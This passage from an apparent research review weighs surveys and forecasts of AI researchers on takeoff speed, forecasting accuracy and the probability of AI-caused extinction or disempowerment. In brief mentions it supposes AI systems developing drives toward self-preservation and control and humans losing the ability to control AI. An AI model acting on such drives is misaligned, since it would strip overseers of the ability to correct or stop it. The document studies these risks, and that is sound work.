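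People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the links were mostly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

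Field suspects that some people are skeptical because they haven't encountered the arguments. An engineer who has only worked with ordinary software will naturally think of switching an AI off, and may not have considered why it might resist. If Field is right, skeptics who read more would become more concerned.

The causation could also run the other way, with concern leading people to study the subject. Most people who know a great deal of theology believed in God before they started studying it, and few researchers will learn the terminology of a danger they consider imaginary. The handful of safety researchers, who are both well read and worried, may also account for some of the link.

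Field ran a small experiment in which respondents read a short passage, chosen at random, before answering the questions again. The four passages were a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, two other warnings about technology, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved, and the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern, because only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage, and five minutes of reading teaches far less than years of study.

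The questions also tested knowledge of terms rather than understanding of the ideas. Half the respondents expected drives toward self-preservation and control to emerge, more than twice as many as knew the term for this idea well. Some jargon outside safety was unfamiliar too, since 41% barely knew Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, so a skeptic could reverse Field's explanation and argue that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work.

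Both processes probably operate, and a single survey can't separate them. It does show that most AI researchers haven't studied the case for extinction, while most safety researchers were attracted by it, so neither group's average answer simply represents expert opinion.

### Track records

Another way to choose among experts is to see who has been right. For years the standard finding was that experts predict AI no better than anyone else. It came from Armstrong and Sotala's paper, which compared 95 predicted dates for human-level AI and found that experts and non-experts made predictions in much the same way, with both groups often choosing dates 15 to 25 years away.

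That comparison was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the data never recorded who was an expert. The spreadsheet had a column for how each person reached a prediction, and one entry was "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read this as a label for experts, and they agree that the finding was an error. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison.

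When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by profession, 54% of those from researchers working specifically on human-level AI were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. This difference doesn't show which group was more accurate. People who expect human-level AI soon are also more likely to spend their careers on it.

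Better evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for events that have since happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. The first three rows below show AI scores on tests of competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and reading long passages.

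| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and superforecasters were further off. The four results are closer to one surprise than four, because language models improved faster than expected on everything at once. The experts gave that surprise perhaps two or three times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would put the ratio at about 65, but only if the four results were independent.

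Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered weapons and energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical member of either group did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't just pessimistic about technology in general.

Experts don't have a dependable advantage on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest, run by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, to forecast AI progress on the MATH and MMLU tests. The contest's professional forecasters underestimated progress, and experts underestimated it even more.

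Experts made the same error in late 2025. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. One reader noted that this was only five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looks.

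The panel's forecast again looked too low in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of the year. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Forecasters also seem to have underestimated AI on the Millennium Prize question. Experts and superforecasters both gave it about a 20% chance by 2030, while Mayland gave it 40%. Live Science reported that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The estimates may have been low partly because forecasters allowed for the prize's two-year wait, which means the question can't formally resolve before late 2028.

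### Are worried forecasters more accurate?

All these misses were in the same direction, which might suggest listening to the people who expected fast progress. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 such people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of this having an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

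They predicted AI benchmark scores fairly well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were nearly as close on a test of machine learning research, somewhat too high on one programming test, and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. But this was easier than the 2022 tournament, because they were forecasting only a year ahead and many had just seen a large jump in AI ability. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

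They were less accurate about events outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did. But the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem was only about a third of what they expected. Knowing a neighboring field didn't necessarily help. Epoch cites a separate study in which biology experts, like superforecasters, drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biological work.

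The most worried forecasters underestimated AI's revenue by almost half, so they weren't simply hyping AI. This is modest support for taking their views on takeoff speed seriously, and much weaker support for their views on extinction.

### Why benchmarks reveal so little about extinction

Several steps separate a high test score from an AI takeover. Epoch notes that the machine learning test has tidy tasks with quick results, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once, so a high score doesn't prove that AI can automate the research. Even if it could, the risk of extinction would also depend on the AI's goals, the defenses against it, and whether it would spare anyone. Two people could therefore make identical forecasts of every benchmark for the next five years and still put the chance of extinction at 1% and 90%.

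The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero.

Waiting to see whether humanity survives doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance over ten years and another gives it 0.1%, with the risk spread evenly. After three years without a catastrophe, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 96.9% chance and the second 99.97%. An observer who began by trusting them equally should now trust the optimist with a probability of

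0.9997 ÷ (0.9997 + 0.969) = 50.8%.

After all ten years, the figure would still be only 52.6%.

Better forecasters wouldn't solve this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems are now probably as accurate as superforecasters on ordinary questions. A company could ask thousands of these systems about extinction, but it would have no resolved cases to check their answers against.

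## What researchers say about takeoff speed

AI researchers have been divided over whether machines that do research would set off an intelligence explosion. In surveys between 2016 and 2023, the typical researcher was close to undecided on this question, but doubted that AI would become vastly better than people within two years of overtaking them. In 2025, researchers closer to the subject mostly took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, although many doubted that progress would become explosive.

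### An even split over the argument

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, helped put the same argument to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The argument was that if AI systems "do nearly all research and development", better AI would "accelerate the pace of technological progress", including progress in AI. In less than five years, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. Respondents chose how likely they thought the argument was "to be broadly correct".

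AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists the 2016 answers beside its own, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) adds the answers from October 2023.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
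| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Number of answers | 232 | 386 | 299 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) notes that a majority chose "about even chance" or higher in each survey. A larger majority, between 67% and 71%, chose "about even chance" or lower. If each person's real answer was the midpoint of the range they picked, the average was about 44% in 2016, 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023.

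The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, but each saw only some of the questions. With 299 answers, a share near 25% could easily be off by five points, so most of the differences between years mean little. The stability of these answers is still striking, because researchers' timelines changed so much. In the 2022 survey, they gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047, apparently because of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

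### Two years and thirty years

Other respondents answered questions about what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some estimated the chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, and others estimated the chance of AI "vastly better than humans at all professions".

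| Median probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Together, the 2023 medians suggest a 10% chance that AI becomes vastly better within two years, a 50% chance that this takes two to 30 years, and a 40% chance that it takes longer or never happens. The typical respondent therefore thought a slow takeoff was much more likely than a fast one.

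The answers varied widely around the medians. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report that the middle half of the 2016 answers ranged from 1% to 25% for vastly better AI within two years, and from 5% to 50% for dramatically faster technological progress.

People can give the argument an even chance of being right and a dramatic speed-up within two years only a 20% chance without contradicting themselves. The argument covers a period of up to five years, and its claim is only that the loop "could" have this effect. Someone might accept that and still expect an obstacle to prevent or delay the speed-up.

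*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported similar results from an earlier survey, which questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching the human level, and a 75% chance that it would do so within 30 years. Both people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and highly cited AI authors thought the two-year takeoff unlikely, but the conference attendees gave it a 15% chance, compared with 5% for the highly cited authors.

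### Much slower than foom

Müller and Bostrom counted a takeoff within two years as fast, but Yudkowsky's classic scenario takes hours to weeks. An 18-month takeoff would count as fast in these surveys, yet it would give governments time to hold hearings, pass laws and perhaps shut down a data center.

The five-year argument is closer to the modern case for an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become about ten times faster in 17 months if *r* stayed near 1.4. But AI Impacts asked about technological progress in general, which includes drugs, aircraft and power stations. Someone who expects AI software to improve ten times faster while laboratories and factories lag behind might reasonably call the argument unlikely.

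A bigger problem is that the two-year period may start too late. An intelligence explosion could begin once AI can do AI research, perhaps long before it can do every other job better and more cheaply than people. Most of the takeoff might then be over before the two years begin.

Many respondents probably didn't see the automation of AI research as the start of a takeoff, because they expected their own job to be among the last to be automated. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. But the forecasts for automating the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 years among people who had studied in Europe to 124 among those who had studied in North America. These forecasts are inconsistent, since AI research is one of the tasks.

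The question about vastly better AI is also hard to interpret, because AI could qualify by being "vastly cheaper" without being more capable. Chan and colleagues report that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls at least ninefold a year. At that rate, an AI that was only slightly cheaper than human workers would cost 81 times less to run two years later. Respondents who took the wording literally should probably have answered much higher than 10%, so most were presumably thinking about ability.

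### Interviews with 25 researchers

Surveys like these show what researchers believe but not why. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were in academia, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

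Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs the whole process. A company scientist said that a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development).

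There was no consensus on an intelligence explosion, and sixteen of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limited computing power and five mentioned limited data, which are also among the main obstacles that Chan and colleagues discuss. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often expected AI to find good ideas harder. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize the important ideas in advance.

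People could also consider automated research dangerous without expecting foom. Eighteen worried that it would make other AI risks worse, and 17 worried that regulation and human understanding would fall behind. Both could happen even if progress only doubled in speed. One scientist at a leading company thought the change would be gradual, and complained that people talk about self-improvement "as if it's something that's not happening today".

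### Why company researchers and academics disagreed

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automating their own work through steady improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating what a doctoral student does.

The participants offered four kinds of explanation:

- **First-hand experience.** A former company researcher said that people inside the labs remember what AI was like two and four years earlier, and remember the arguments against further progress that "just turned out to be false".
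- **Incentives.** Companies need investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. One company researcher thought academics could lose funding if they discussed these scenarios.
- **Self-selection.** Some academics who strongly believe in rapid progress leave to join the companies.
- **Academic culture.** AI has a long history of broken promises, and reviewers reward criticism. One participant said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

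Only first-hand experience would give company researchers a better claim to be right. The other explanations could produce the same disagreement whether or not an explosion was coming. Interviews at a single point in time can't distinguish between the explanations, but following people who move from universities to companies might. If newcomers already hold the company view when they arrive, self-selection explains more of the split. If they adopt it later, experience or workplace pressure must explain some of it.

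It is unwise to treat 20 out of 25 as 80% of AI researchers because of how the participants were recruited. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about 14% took part. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and eight through conference workshops, some of which were about self-improving AI or AI that does science. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. Field and colleagues deliberately looked for people who disagreed, but researchers who find the subject silly were still unlikely to be invited or to take an hour for it.

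Field also grouped the participants' reasons into themes without a second person independently doing the same. Claude, an AI model, sorted the transcripts into categories for the charts comparing companies with academia. The interviews are therefore more useful for understanding the arguments than for counting how many people accept them.

### A pilot forecast of threefold acceleration

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters for the probability of a much more precisely defined acceleration in AI progress. The study measured progress in "effective compute", which counts both bigger training runs and better algorithms. If a new model is trained with twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

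The acceleration would count as threefold if, at some point before 2029, effective compute grew as much in two years as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. At a hypothetical rate of tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold over those six years. It would then have to grow a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold a year.

The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up, and that the supply of computing power was unlikely to accelerate greatly.

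METR then asked for forecasts assuming that evaluations showed AI doing better than human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month. The median forecasts were then nearly the same, at 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Almost all of the change was in the superforecasters' forecasts. Assuming evidence of success at day-long research tasks made little difference to either group, because many participants already expected AI to succeed at these by 2027.

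Even in this scenario, both groups thought a threefold acceleration would probably not happen by 2029. The experts considered it more likely than not only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They evidently thought replacing people was much harder than outperforming them on a set of projects. Some superforecasters remained much more skeptical even under the stronger assumption.

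The groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked how likely four extreme events were, using measures such as world energy use doubling or halving in a single year and disasters on the scale of Covid. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' was above 18%. Assuming that AI progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap.

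The written explanations help account for this. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that human-level AI had arrived, and expected such AI to transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether it meant that, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes. So people can nearly agree about takeoff speed and still disagree enormously about its consequences.

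These numbers are only suggestive because there were so few participants. The median of eight answers is the average of the middle two, so it may hardly change even if other participants change their answers a lot. METR also warns that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude and that its experts, only one of whom had a doctorate in computer science, don't represent AI experts in general.

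### What has happened since

All these forecasts predate the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026. Many of the researchers had already underestimated AI. In 2023 their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. OpenAI published its solution to one in September 2026, less than three years later.

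That is a large error, but it mostly concerns how soon AI would reach a high level, and people who were wrong about that could still be right that progress will slow down afterward. The length of software tasks that AI can complete is also mostly evidence about timing. One company scientist told Field and colleagues in 2025 that this length was doubling about every four months, and expected it to reach 40 hours after perhaps five more doublings. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, puts the doubling time during 2025 at about three and a half months. That is slightly faster than the scientist's estimate, but a steady trend is compatible with either fast or slow takeoff.

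The Anthropic measurements are more directly relevant to the pilot. METR's estimate of roughly a doubling is below the threefold threshold, but it uses a later baseline than 2018 to 2024 and is based on test scores rather than effective compute.

As a rough guide, if the two baselines were equivalent and the pace stayed at twice the old rate throughout 2027, it would have to average four times the old rate in 2028 for the two-year average to reach three times that rate. That is demanding, but METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the year ahead. The superforecasters' 8% now looks too low, and the experts' 20% may be too.

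By spring 2026, the experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel had raised their expectations of AI's impact. Repeating the AI Impacts questions today might therefore produce higher numbers, although the answers barely changed between 2016 and 2023 despite rapid progress.

### Takeoff within days or weeks

Neither these surveys nor the interviews asked for the probability of a takeoff within days or weeks, and Field and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion sets no time limit. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute designed a survey wave to examine how AI might speed up its own development, but even that wave used indirect measures, such as coding scores and hiring.

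The AI Impacts answers set a rough upper limit on the probability of a three-week takeoff. A takeoff that lasts three weeks also lasts less than two years, so anyone who gives a takeoff of under two years a 10% chance should give a three-week takeoff 10% or less. This limit holds only if the takeoff starts when AI becomes better than people at every task. Someone who expects a three-week takeoff to start earlier, when AI first automates AI research, could consistently give it a higher probability.

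About a quarter of the 2016 respondents gave the two-year version a probability of 1% or less, so they presumably thought classic foom nearly impossible. Another quarter gave it 25% or more, but it is unclear whether they were imagining three weeks or 20 months.

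## What researchers say about extinction risk

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the typical participant gave advanced AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Between 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the question's wording, yet most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. In a different survey, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI.

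### Who took part in the 2023 survey

The 5% figure comes from the same AI Impacts survey that asked about takeoff speed. Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people and offered them $50 each to take part, and 2,778 (15%) responded. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025, two years after the survey.

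Only 10% of the participants said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in the group's *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but they don't appear to be out yet. The latest available answers therefore predate the break-ins and the acceleration of 2026.

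### Four ways of asking

All participants answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that outdo people at every task). They had to assume that such machines will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant was also due to get one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". These three questions didn't require any assumption.

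| Event | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third event can't be more likely than the second, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could ruin humanity. But different people answered the two questions. For the second event, 47% of them answered 10% or higher, compared with 51% for the third, a gap that could easily be chance. Because people like round numbers, few answers fall between 5% and 10%, so the median jumped from 5% to 10% once more than half of the answers were 10% or higher.

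None of the four questions asked about extinction alone. People could survive permanent disempowerment, so 5% isn't the typical researcher's probability that everyone dies. Grace lists this among the survey's main weaknesses, and says there is some evidence that literal extinction was only a small part of what participants had in mind.

The median for the first question was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. A different team offered the same five outcomes to researchers in 2019 and got a median of 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. The average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of researchers giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, their forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Researchers as a group did not become more afraid of powerful AI as they came to expect it sooner, although the 2022 survey was much smaller and covered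 only two of the conferences.

### Optimists who see a chance of ruin

In 2023, 68% of participants thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance. For example, someone who expects a 60% chance of good outcomes, 25% neutral, 10% bad and 5% extremely bad would count as an optimist.

The participants' views on policy were also mixed. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but 39% said faster AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 35% chose slower progress. More than half (55%) thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

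### Were the questions loaded?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts.

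The survey partly tests that objection. If the assumption had inflated the answers, answers to the questions without it should have been lower. They were slightly higher, but those questions also defined the bad outcome differently.

Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to test. He argues that asking people for the probability of extinction suggests it is a serious possibility, and that someone who has never considered it may feel that zero is an arrogant answer. AI Impacts replies that half the participants answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example. Comparing the two halves' answers about extinction would be a good test of whether the order mattered, but Grace doesn't report it.

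Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He said it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen. Most of the questions do leave the cause open. A participant who answered 5% might have been thinking of terrorists using AI to design a virus, which has little to do with Yudkowsky's argument. The question about losing control is closer to that argument, and its median answer was the highest of the four.

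Some critics also point to the survey's funders, which include organizations associated with effective altruism. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder. She adds that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then deliberately introduce it elsewhere. She told Scientific American that at least one survey should establish whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is a good reason to ask the question, but Dietterich is right that most participants probably didn't analyze the risk carefully before answering.

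### The 85% who didn't reply

Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). In the discussion under it, one reader doubted that a survey with a 15% response rate could show what AI researchers in general think. Christiano asked in reply how large the bias might be. The reader later said that some medical journals won't publish surveys with response rates below 60%.

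Take 40% as a round figure for the share of participants who gave at least 10%, and call them worried. Suppose worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others. If *p* is the share of worried people among all the researchers invited, then

3p ÷ (3p + 1 − p) = 0.40, so p = 0.40 ÷ 2.2 = 18%.

Christiano rounded this to 20%. The same formula works for other assumptions.

| Worried researchers' likelihood of answering, compared with others | Worried share of all researchers |
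|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 50% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 31% |
| Twice | 25% |
| Three times | 18% |

About 15% of the researchers invited to take the survey responded, and 40% of those gave 10% or more. Even if nobody who ignored the survey would have done so, that is 6% of everyone invited, or about 1,100 published AI researchers.

Christiano thought a threefold bias was implausibly large, because the invitation didn't mention risk and the biggest differences in response rates between groups, such as academia and industry, were about 1.5-fold. He considered anything from 30% to 50% reasonable. AI Impacts adds that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so not many quit over the questions about extinction. Participants who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and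 they are unlikely to have joined out of strong interest in the subject.

Some people do decline surveys because of their opinions, as Dietterich did. AI Impacts asked people who skipped the 2024 survey why, and two of the 12 who replied cited the consequences they expected from such research. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers. She suspected that busy senior people were underrepresented, and invitees with at least 1,000 citations were in fact only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. But of those who did take part, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all participants.

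Response bias could change the median more easily than it could overturn the finding that many researchers see a substantial risk. In the survey, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If people with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true median would fall below 5%. A bias of that size is quite possible, but it is much harder for bias to account for the large minority who gave 10% or more.

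### Round numbers and shifting dates

Joshua Blake pointed out in a comment on Grace's post that people who aren't used to estimating small probabilities may write "5%" when they mean "unlikely, but who knows". Blake suggested treating 5% as an upper bound on the typical researcher's real estimate.

Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would naturally write 0% or 1%. She adds that many people gave much higher numbers, and are unlikely to have meant tiny ones. Her reply works well against the idea that 5% really means one in a million, but less well against the idea that it means 1% or 2%. In another study, members of the public gave far lower estimates after seeing examples of rare events. Grace doubts that AI researchers would react the same way, because those who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher estimates than the rest. Their median was 9%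 on the direct questions.

The wording made a far larger difference to the forecasts of when AI would reach human level. The even-chance date was 2047 for machines that outdo people at every task, but 2116 for machines that outdo them at every occupation. The dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is a collection of tasks. The format of the question about tasks also mattered. People who gave a year for each probability put the even chance 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

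Grace and colleagues can't explain the 69-year gap, and they say such gaps are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They deliberately ask the same question in several ways so that readers can see the problem. The answers about extinction were much more consistent, but this is only mildly reassuring, because the three direct questions used nearly the same words and small changes of opinion don't show up when most people answer either 5% or 10%.

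The dates also affect what the extinction figures mean. If human-level AI might arrive in 2047 or in 2116, a 5% risk with no time frame could threaten the participants or their great-grandchildren.

### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) took a different approach because they object to asking researchers for such probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) argues that these forecasts hide the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' views and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In June and July 2024, the team surveyed people who had recently posted AI papers online and analyzed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

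Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk. The team sorted the answers by hand and could place each one in up to three categories.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| The public misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

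People with similar fears may also appear in the categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment, but adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%. Researchers in the survey were also optimistic overall, since 87% thought AI's benefits would outweigh or balance its risks and 9% thought the risks were greater.

Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls the results a corrective to media hype about extinction. But in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam also notes that existential risk was about as common a worry in academia as in industry, which suggests the idea has spread beyond a Silicon Valley niche.

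The UCL survey is larger than the AI Impacts one, but non-response is a bigger problem for it. The team emailed 99,516 people and analyzed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The team offered no payment, and AI Impacts complains that it reports no attempt to measure or reduce non-response bias. The survey is also old by AI standards. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that it predates reasoning models.

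### Why both surveys can be right

A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance at some unknown date and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. Similarly, few homeowners would name fire as their main worry about their house, but many buy insurance against it.

The AI Impacts participants showed the same pattern. The survey asked how much concern each of 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. If AI Impacts had asked the UCL question, it might well have received similar answers.

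So the UCL result doesn't show that researchers consider extinction impossible or even very unlikely. O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define the term, but people who expect AI to remain ordinary software would be unlikely to agree.

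The UCL result raises a question about how firmly researchers hold their 5% estimates. A 5% chance of literal extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which ought to outweigh most of the worries in the table. Some researchers may think the danger is distant, or that it would leave people alive but powerless. Others probably give a number when asked but rarely think about it otherwise. In the discussion of the AI Impacts survey, Christiano similarly thought the typical machine learning researcher hadn't considered AI's long-term effects very seriously, but found a range of bad outcomes intuitively plausible.

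### Catastrophes much smaller than extinction

A 2026 study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts estimated that if governments and companies took no new precautions, there would be about a 21% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030, and about a 17% chance of one from misaligned AI.

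But this study counts $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can do that much damage. Someone can therefore consistently give misaligned AI a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and a much smaller chance of ever killing everyone.

The percentages for different risks can't be added together, because one disaster could fall under several headings. An AI that helped someone build a biological weapon might count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, and people who specialize in a danger may be inclined to think it is large. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe that kills at least about 800 million people by 2030.

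The study is more useful for showing how much experts think precautions could help. Assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, they lowered their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI from about 17% to 9%, and of one from dangerous capabilities to 12%. The instructions didn't specify the measures, so each expert could imagine a different policy. Still, most of these experts evidently think the danger can be reduced, at least over five years.

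### A group chosen for its concern

In February 2026, 59 people attending an invitation-only summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the average was 34%. Nine people put it at 70% or more.

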